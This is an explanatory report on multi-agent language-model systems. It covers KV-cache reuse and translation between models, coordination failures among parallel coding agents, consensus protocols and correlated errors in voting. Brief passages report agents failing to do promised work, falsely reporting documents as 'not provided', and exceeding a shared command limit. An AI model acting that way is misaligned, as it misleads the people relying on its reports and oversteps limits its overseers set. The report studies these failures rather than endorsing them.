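Many variants differ from their base model only by a *LoRA adapter*, a small set of extra weights that changes its behavior. Rajput (2026), in *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters*, tested two adapters on a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights. The base model read the prompt, and the adapted model took over at the last token. With a prompt of about 8,000 tokens, the time to the first token of the answer fell from 486 to 30 milliseconds. This excludes the time the base model spent reading the prompt, but several adapters can share that reading.

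The loss of quality was smaller than in DroidSpeak's tests but inconsistent. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 54.4% to 49.8% for one adapter, but by only 0.8 points for an adapter trained with another seed. On questions about supplied documents, reusing the cache did no harm with 700 tokens of context but lowered the score by 6.6 points with about 2,000. Reuse also made answers longer. The share of mathematics answers that hit the length limit rose from 15% to 30%, and the average answer took longer to finish even though it started sooner.

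Adapters may be more tolerant because they change less of the model, but this is a guess, since the two studies used different models and tests. An exact solution is to train the adapter to stay off until the prompt reaches a set phrase, so the cache before that phrase is the same as the base model's. Rajput notes that Activated LoRA does this. *LRAgent* (2026) instead stores one copy of the part of the values that comes from the base weights, and keeps the part that depends on the adapters separately.

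### Separately trained models

*CacheLink* (2026) points out that when a long task moves from a small model to a larger one, the larger model can't directly use the smaller one's cache. Even if separately trained models converge on representations that are similar up to a rotation, the cache still can't be used directly, because attention depends on the individual coordinates.

A *learned map* can translate one model's cache into the other's, much as one can translate stored search vectors. An operator fits the map to the caches both models produce for the same texts.

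In *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families*, Heo, Shafipour and colleagues (2026) translated caches between models of different sizes from the same family. For each layer of the receiver, they chose the sender's layers that best predicted it, removed the position-dependent rotation from the keys, fitted a linear map on 500 texts, and then applied the rotation that the receiver uses. Fitting took 47 to 87 minutes on eight GPUs. The table shows how much of its accuracy the receiver kept when it used a translated cache instead of its own. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most likely of four continuations of a text.

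| Sender and receiver (billions of weights) | Average of five tests | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 to 32 | 97.6% | 97.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3, 8 to 32 | 87.5% | 95.2% | 68.8% |
| Ministral 3, 3 to 8 | 76.2% | 93.3% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 to 70 | 72.8% | 94.4% | 18.2% |
| Ministral 3, 3 to 14 | 44.2% | 68.0% | 3.2% |
| Ministral 3, 8 to 14 | 41.6% | 58.7% | 1.6% |

An operator who tested only HellaSwag would approve the Llama map, although it ruins the model's ability to do mathematics. Worked solutions are probably affected more because each step builds on the last. The averages also understate the failures, since a model that normally scores 80% on a four-choice test would keep 31% of its accuracy by guessing. After a correction for guessing, the last two pairs kept only 15% and 11% of their accuracy.

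Across pairs, how well a map predicted the receiver's numbers was almost unrelated to how well the receiver then performed. Performance depends more on whether the errors fall on coordinates that attention uses. Heo and colleagues compared attention's output when using the real cache with its output when using the translated one, and the similarity between the two correlated with retained HellaSwag accuracy at 0.57. A nonlinear map raised the worst pair's HellaSwag figure from 58.7% to 95.5%.

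Translating the smaller Qwen3 model's cache for 32,000 tokens took 0.28 seconds, while the larger model needed 7 seconds to read the text. When conversations moved back and forth between these two models, the smaller one's answers lost about a third of a point per turn compared with its usual quality. This loss is harmless over ten turns but could add up in a long session.

The method in *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) works across model families. Both models read the question, then a trained network called a fuser combines their caches and adds the result to the receiver's cache. A learned switch controls which layers get the addition. Because the models can split text into different tokens, the system pairs each of the receiver's tokens with the sender's token that covers most of the same characters. The table averages results from four multiple-choice tests for a receiver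 with 0.6 billion weights and a sender with 0.5 billion.

| What the receiver used | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The sender's translated cache in place of its own | 20.7% |
| Its own cache | 37.0% |
| Its own cache, after ordinary fine-tuning | 41.5% |
| Text written by the sender | 42.6% |
| Its own cache, fused with that of a second copy of itself | 46.4% |
| Its own cache, fused with the sender's | 48.0% |

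Replacing the cache outright gave answers no better than guessing. Fusing the caches scored 5.4 points higher than passing text, and on one test it took 0.40 seconds per question instead of 1.52. But using a second copy of the receiver in place of the other model still produced about 9.5 of the 11 points gained, so most of the improvement came from training the fuser and only about 1.5 points came from the other model's knowledge.

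Cheng and colleagues ran their test with invented facts on a published Cache-to-Cache fuser for larger models. The receiver scored about 23% whether it got the cache for the right question or for a different one, so they detected no transfer of the facts. The fuser was trained on examples in which both models received the same text, so it may never have learned to pass on information that only the sender had.

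*Think Before You Speak* (2026) reports that taking a weighted average of the caches of two Qwen3 models of different sizes, with no trained adapter, improves the receiver's results. This looks like an exception to the need for translation. The two models' coordinates may already correspond to some extent. The method requires caches of the same dimensions, and the tests covered only models with a shared tokenizer.

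### Describing a state by shared reference inputs

Both models can represent an input by its similarity to each of a set of reference inputs, called *anchors*, which avoids translating one model's coordinates into the other's. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, call this list of similarities a *relative representation*. They measure similarity by the cosine, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths.

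In the swapped-feature example, the sender encodes "How do I get my money back?" as (0.9, 0.1) and the receiver encodes it as (0.1, 0.9). The anchors are three policies that both models have processed.

| Anchor | Sender's coordinates | Receiver's coordinates | Similarity to the question, sender | Similarity to the question, receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund policy | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
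| Exchange policy | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Shipping policy | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.11 | 0.11 |

For the exchange policy, the sender's dot product is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.78. The receiver's is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.8, the same sum in a different order. Swapping the coordinates also keeps every vector the same length, so the question has the same description in both models, (0.99, 0.86, 0.11).

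Rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling all the vectors also leaves the similarities unchanged, but stretching a single coordinate or shifting every vector by the same amount changes them. For example, if one model's refund feature were ten times as large, the question's similarity to the exchange policy would rise from 0.86 to almost 1.

Moschella and colleagues tested the idea on about 20,000 English words in FastText and Word2Vec, two sets of word vectors trained on different data. The average cosine similarity between a word's two original vectors was only 0.01. With 300 randomly chosen words as anchors, the average rose to 0.86, and a word's nearest match in the other set was usually the word itself.

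They also stitched the early layers of one network to the later layers of another without training an adapter. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) recounts that this worked between networks with different seeds or designs, and across languages. But the receiving layers have to take similarities as their input. An existing language model's cache holds keys and values in that model's own coordinates, so an operator can't simply put relative representations into it. The choice of anchors also matters, because if every anchor is about shipping, two different refund questions may get nearly the same description.

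### What is lost without text

People can't read a cache as they would a text message. How serious this is depends on what the cache contains. If it represents a document or a logged conversation, the text still exists, so an auditor can have a trusted copy of the model read that text and compare the resulting cache with the one that was passed. LatentMAS's agents produce no text for the steps they take between receiving a cache and passing it on. Zou and colleagues added a debug mode that turns these steps into words, but the words may leave out something that the next agent uses.

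Text also stops many small errors. If a rounding or hardware error shifts a score by 0.01 in the refund example, the sender still writes "look up the order" under greedy decoding, so the error doesn't reach the receiver, whereas a cache would pass it on. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes how each agent in a chain like LatentMAS forwards everything it received along with its own additions. An early fault can therefore reach every later agent without appearing in any message. A bad cache can strongly steer an answer, as it did for the receivers that followed the wrong facts 64% of the time.

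An update to either model can break the exchange. After fine-tuning, critical layers may need recomputing, and after a new pretraining run, the old maps are useless. Five models that all exchange caches need 20 maps, one for each direction between each pair. Heo and colleagues' maps take up 4 to 12 gigabytes each, so a full set to rebuild and test would be 80 to 240 gigabytes. Serving programs also arrange their caches differently and store them at different precisions, and *Unified AI Gateway* (2026) warns that connecting them one pair at a time takes more work as versions multiply. Every cache should therefore include a hash of the weights, tokenizer and serving configuration that produced it, and a receiver should read the text instead if it doesn't accept the hash.

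Supporters of direct exchange reply that text loses information too. Fu and colleagues give the example of a coding model that sends a writing model written instructions on where to insert some content. The instructions are ambiguous, so the writing model puts the content in the wrong place, whereas the coding model's cache also conveys what the formatting marks mean. *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (2026) likewise describes text as a lossy compression of an agent's state.

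Internal states can carry information that text leaves out, but the receiver may not be able to use it. In the Cache-to-Cache tests, the other model's cache added only about 1.5 points beyond what a second copy of the receiver provided, and on ordinary benchmarks LatentMAS's agents did about as well with the wrong cache. Before giving up readable messages for better answers, an operator can repeat Cheng and colleagues' test on the actual task by swapping in another task's cache. If accuracy stays the same, the receiver isn't using what the sender worked out about that task.

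## Coordinating instances that share weights but not context

Instances usually see only part of each other's contexts, even when they exchange messages or caches, so two of them can produce incompatible work even on faultless hardware. Hashing the weights wouldn't detect this problem, because the weights are identical.

### How contexts come to differ

Hydari and Iqbal describe an agent as a loop. In each round, the program around the model builds a context from the user's goal, the conversation so far, stored notes, the available tools and any data returned from outside. The model writes text, and the program turns it into an action, such as a database query, and adds the result to the next context. Two instances can diverge at any of these points. They may have different instructions, query the same database a minute apart and get different rows, or keep notes that leave out different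 details.

Two instances given the same facts will still have different activations if they read them in a different order, because a model computes each token's activations from the tokens before it. For example, one instance might read the refund policy before the complaint, and the other might read it after.

### Two agents and two data formats

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a function that returns a list to code written to receive a dictionary. A list keeps items in sequence, while a dictionary stores each item under a key, such as an order number.

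Suppose two instances of one model are working on an online shop's code. One developer asks instance A for a function that returns a customer's refunds. The code A has read prints monthly reports in date order, so A returns a list. Another developer asks instance B for a page that shows the refund for a given order. B has read code that looks everything up by order number, so it writes the page to look up refunds in a dictionary. Both choices are reasonable, and both pieces of work pass their own tests. They are in different files, so they merge without a conflict. The program fails when the page uses order number 1047 as an index into a list of three refunds.

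A small calculation shows how the same weights can produce both choices. Suppose the model has two internal numbers, one for how strongly the context suggests ordered reports and one for how strongly it suggests lookups. A list's score is twice the first number, and a dictionary's is twice the second. In A's context the numbers are 1.0 and 0.5, so the scores are 2.0 and 1.0, and A chooses a list with 73% probability. In B's context the numbers are 0.5 and 1.0, so B chooses a dictionary with the same probability.

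Once A has written its function, the code in its context might raise its first number to 2.0. The scores are then 4.0 and 1.0, and the probability that A uses a list again is 95%. If A also writes "refunds are lists" in its notes, a later instance that reads them will start with the same preference.

### Separating context from sampling

If both instances had A's context and sampled independently, they would choose different formats 39.3% of the time, which is the noise floor described in the section on measurement. With their own contexts, they choose different formats 60.7% of the time. The additional 21.4 points come from the difference in context.

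Greedy decoding would remove the sampling noise, so two instances with the same context would always choose the same format. But it would make the context problem worse, because A and B would always choose different formats.

An operator can run this comparison on real agents by saving both contexts and drawing several answers from each. If giving both instances the same context reduces their disagreement to the level found among repeated answers from one instance, the missing text was the cause.

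Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, reports an experiment in which three teams commit, undo and reapply changes to one shared setting, and a language model has to give the setting's current value. When the model could see the last event, it solved all 40 tasks. When that event was hidden, three histories looked identical but each had a different right answer, so no strategy could be right more than a third of the time on average. The model then solved 12 to 17 tasks, whether it reasoned for longer, took a majority vote over several samples or split the work into roles. Adding one sentence that stated the event brought the score back to 40.

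Heng also proves the general rule that an agent can be sure of acting correctly only if at least one action is correct in all the situations that would look the same to it. Messages between agents don't help if none of them has seen the deciding fact.

### Choosing alike without messages

Sometimes instances have all the facts they need but must choose the same one of several equally good options without communicating. Game theorists study this with coordination games, in which players win only if they choose the same answer. People often succeed by picking an option that stands out. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave language models 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham.

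The measure was the probability that two randomly chosen players give the same answer. If eight of ten players choose 50 and two choose 1, 58 of the 90 ordered pairs match, so the probability is 0.64.

The models matched each other more often than people did when told only to pick an answer. When told to coordinate, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where some answers stood out for cultural reasons. Models from one family coordinated substantially better than a mixed group because their answers varied less, which is encouraging for coordination between copies of a single model.

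More reasoning didn't help. In its logs, GPT-oss-120B often argued at length and then chose the first option in a randomly shuffled list. If two instances follow that rule but see four options in independently shuffled orders, they match only 25% of the time. Showing every instance the options in the same order fixes this without extra computation.

### Teams that work in parallel

Mediratta and colleagues tested instances on pairs of programming requests for real open-source projects. In some pairs, the requests share an interface, as in the refund example. In others, they conflict over the same code, but there is a solution that satisfies both. The table shows how often the merged code met both requests when the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. It covers 35 pairs of the first kind and 50 of the second. Costs are based on token counts weighted by price and are relative to a single agent given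 both requests.

| Arrangement | Success, shared interface | Success, same code | Cost, shared interface | Cost, same code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 86% | 62% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One agent that delegates to two others | 77% | 58% | 1.18 | 1.58 |
| Two agents, one after the other | 77% | 54% | 1.12 | 1.18 |
| In parallel, unaware of each other | 57% | 16% | 1.14 | 1.17 |
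| In parallel, aware of each other | 60% | 26% | 1.21 | 1.14 |
| In parallel, with messages in a shared file | 63% | 20% | 1.43 | 1.42 |
| In parallel, with checkpoints in a shared file | 71% | 22% | 1.43 | 1.63 |
| In parallel, with checkpoints through inboxes | 77% | 32% | 1.39 | 2.23 |
| In parallel, with messages and each other's request | 83% | 56% | 1.31 | 2.74 |

The single agent sampled its answers too, so sampling can't explain the fall from 62% to 16%. Telling each agent the other's request recovered most of the loss, which suggests that missing context was the main cause. But those agents were also told to solve both problems together, and in 15% of their conversations one of them did all the work.

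Many of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance. The rise from 57% to 60%, for example, comes from a single pair of requests. But six set-ups with open-weight models show the same large drop, from 60% to 19% on average for requests that compete for the same code and from 72% to 53% for those that share an interface. Because the researchers chose requests that need coordination, these rates don't measure how often ordinary work would fail.

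Older models had similar trouble. In *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed about 25% of joint programming tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent doing both parts. On a smaller set of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is expected if each agent adds another feature that can fail. But if features failed independently at the rate implied by the two-agent result, success would be about 57% with three agents and 47% with four, so coordination probably got harder as well.

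### Where the teams fail

The mismatch between a list and a dictionary is typical. In 53% of the failures on requests that share an interface, the two halves merged cleanly but used different names, function inputs or outputs, or data shapes.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly described its work and the other proceeded as if that work didn't exist. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised, and in 26% communication broke down, for instance because a question got no reply. Messages reduced merge conflicts but didn't significantly raise the success rate. In one case, two agents agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed the values their code should use.

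*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) covered seven programs for running teams of agents and over 200 tasks, and sorted 14 kinds of failure into three groups: poor specifications, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of the result. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) cites one breakdown in which specifications accounted for about 42% of failures and misalignment for about 37%. Specification failures include unclear roles and missing stopping rules, so an operator should check the instructions before adding more communication between agents.

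Agents also accept each other's claims too readily. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) examined over 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organizations and held private documents. It found no case of an agent checking another agent's factual claim against a source. Some agents reported a document as "not provided" without ever contacting the agent that held it. Whether agents contacted others depended mostly on whether the task's wording said who had the missing documents.

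### Remedies and their costs

Running agents one after another recovers much of the loss for about the same number of tokens, but it takes longer. If each agent needs an hour, ten agents need ten hours in sequence but might need only one in parallel. The second agent can also undo the first one's work, which happened in 23% of handoffs on requests that compete for the same code.

One instance can instead make all the shared decisions. It needs to see every request that affects them, which makes it a bottleneck in a large project, and its mistakes affect every other instance. A less centralized option is to give each contested piece of code an owner. When agents knew each other's requests, they succeeded in 61% of the runs where they named an owner and 29% of the runs where they didn't. Work that is easy to divide may also be easier to complete, so naming an owner may not explain the whole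 difference.

A *shared record of decisions* lets every instance read the same entry, such as "refunds are a dictionary keyed by order number". An edit history is a poor substitute. Mediratta and colleagues found that showing it to agents doubled the share of handoffs in which the second agent overwrote the first one's work, from 15% to 30%. The transcripts suggest that agents often mistook the earlier edits for failed attempts at their own request. Each entry in the record should therefore probably give the reason for the decision and name the work that depends on it.

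Instances also have to read the record in time and respect it. *Before the Pull Request* (2026) tested advisory leases, which are notes that claim a task but don't stop other agents from starting it. Leases alone didn't prevent agents from repeating each other's discoveries, but leases combined with shared state did. The system should number the record's versions and reject any change based on an old one. If A and B both read version 3 and A then writes version 4, B should have to read version 4 before writing.

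*Explicit agreement before acting* should catch a format mismatch early, but only if agents wait for the agreement before starting work. In Mediratta and colleagues' tests, agents discussed the right subject in most conversations and often reached a concrete agreement. Yet they left about a third of the messages unread, and they read only 21% to 23% before making their first edit. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) notes that agents work within seconds, so a conflict warning often arrives after the conflicting code has been written. It recommends planning the order of work in advance.

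The surrounding program can enforce the wait by blocking edits until both instances have accepted the same interface. A short test that passes A's output to B's code would then check whether both followed it. Coordinating this way uses extra tokens and adds idle time, which is hard to justify for tasks that don't affect each other.

Instances can settle conflicts without discussion by following *fixed rules*. For example, an existing format could take priority over a new one, and if neither format exists yet, the instance with the lower number could choose. Such rules are easy to apply and predictable, but they sometimes lead to the worse option and can't cover every case.

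The program has to enforce shared limits itself. In another of Heng's tests, a team of three agents was allowed to run 20 commands in total. The team exceeded the limit in all five runs, and in four of five when the agents could see the live count. When the program refused the 21st command, no run exceeded the limit. Five runs per condition is few, but it is clear how a team can exceed the limit even with a live count, since two agents that both see a count of 19 can each run one more command and reach 21.

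### What replication protocols guarantee

Database engineers have long worked on a related problem, keeping several copies of a program in the same state. Protocols such as Paxos and Raft make the copies agree on one order of inputs. Suppose an account allows $100 in refunds and receives requests for $60 and $50. Each copy approves whichever request it processes first and refuses the other. Copies that process the requests in the same order make the same decisions, provided they start in the same state and the program is deterministic.

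A shared log can give several instances the same context, but their answers will match only if their arithmetic and random draws also match, as described in the section on copies with the same weights. It's often simpler to have one instance answer, record that answer in the log, and have the others reuse it.

The protocol doesn't make the answer correct. If the policy allows refunds for 30 days and every instance misreads it as 60, the protocol will still order their wrong approvals consistently. It doesn't make their reasoning identical either, since two instances can approve one refund for different reasons and then disagree about the next.

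Some protocols also tolerate participants that behave arbitrarily. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) cites the classical result that a group of deterministic participants that can all message each other needs at least 3B + 1 members and at least B + 1 rounds of messages to tolerate B bad participants. Tolerating one bad participant therefore requires at least four members and two rounds. Language models that were only instructed to reach agreement failed to do so even when they were well within these limits.

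Instances of the same model can fail to agree even when all of them are honest. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) gave instances of one model random starting numbers between 0 and 50. The instances had to settle on one of these numbers and vote to stop within 50 rounds, and they had no stake in which number won. Only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded, and most of the failures were timeouts. The success rate fell from 46.6% with four instances to 33.3% with sixteen. With the larger of the two models tested, merely mentioning that malicious agents might be present lowered the success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

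These were small models, with 8 and 14 billion weights, and the larger one did far better (67.4% against 15.8%), so current commercial models may do better still. But the task can be done without intelligence, because the instances will agree after one exchange if each instance sends its starting number to the others and then takes the lowest. Ordinary code should therefore run the agreement protocol, with the language models only supplying the proposals.

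### Voting among copies

Another way to use several instances is to ask them all the same question and take the majority answer. If three copies are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right whenever all three are right or exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

Majority voting improves accuracy only to the extent that the copies' errors are independent. Suppose that in half the cases the three copies share a single draw, so they are all right or all wrong together. The majority is then right in 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.972 = 93.6% of cases. If they share a draw in every case, accuracy stays at 90% despite using three times the compute. Adding copies doesn't remove shared errors, so with half the cases shared, even a thousand copies couldn't exceed 95%.

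Shared errors also make agreement weaker evidence that an answer is correct. When the three copies agree on a yes-or-no question, they are wrong about once in 730 times if their errors are independent, but about once in 17 with half the cases shared.

Apart from small numerical differences, copies with the same weights and context differ only in their random draws, so voting mainly makes the answer the model already favours more likely to be chosen. If the model is right 40% of the time on a yes-or-no question, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time. Voting helps when the model is usually right. It can't supply a fact that is missing from every context, as Heng's hidden-event test showed.

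### How often models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The average was 42% in one collection of test results and 60% in another, at least roughly double the baselines. Two related Llama models reached 97%. Agreement was higher for models with the same developer, the same basic design or similar sizes. It was also higher for more accurate models, so an operator who replaces weak voters with better ones may gain less independence than hoped. Copies with identical weights should share even more errors than two related models.

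These percentages overstate how often models fail together because they leave out the cases where only one model is wrong. Suppose two models each get 10 of 100 questions wrong. They both miss four of the same questions and give the same wrong answer on three. They agree on 75% of the questions they both missed, but on only 19% (3 of 16) of the questions that at least one of them missed. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) counts errors the second way. It also draws five answers per question from each model, so the result doesn't depend on a single sample.

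Models from different developers can still make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. Some of that shortfall may come from weaker models in the group rather than from shared errors. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), all four models were wrong on the same six of 46 questions, but the sample was too small to show that they chose the same wrong options more often than they would by chance.

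### Sameness and simultaneous failure

Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* argues that agents built on the same or similar models share blind spots, so one unusual input can make all of them fail at once. To an operator, this failure looks like agreement. Average reliability doesn't reveal the risk. If 1,000 instances each fail on 1% of days independently, about ten fail on a typical day and the other 990 can take over their work. If they all fail on the same days, the average is still ten a day, but all 1,000 are down on one day in 100. Instances in contact with one another don't always act alike, though. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the same action in the Hugging Face incident that METR and Redwood Research examined.

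A majority vote among different models can be more accurate than one among copies of a better model. Three different models that are each right 85% of the time, with independent errors, produce a correct majority 93.9% of the time. Three copies of a model that is right 90% of the time produce one 93.6% of the time if they give the same answer on a random half of the questions and err independently on the rest. But if the different models also give the same answer on a random fifth of the questions, their majority is right only 92.1% of the time, less often than that of the copies. An operator can find out which group is better by running both on questions with known answers and comparing how often each majority is right.

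Using different models also makes answers less consistent from one request to the next, which works against the aim of keeping copies interchangeable. One compromise is to serve users with copies of a single model and check important decisions another way. Gradient Institute suggests human review, rule-based checks and judges from a different model lineage. In the refund example, a second copy that reads A's code might well approve the list, but a test that runs both pieces of code together would fail immediately.
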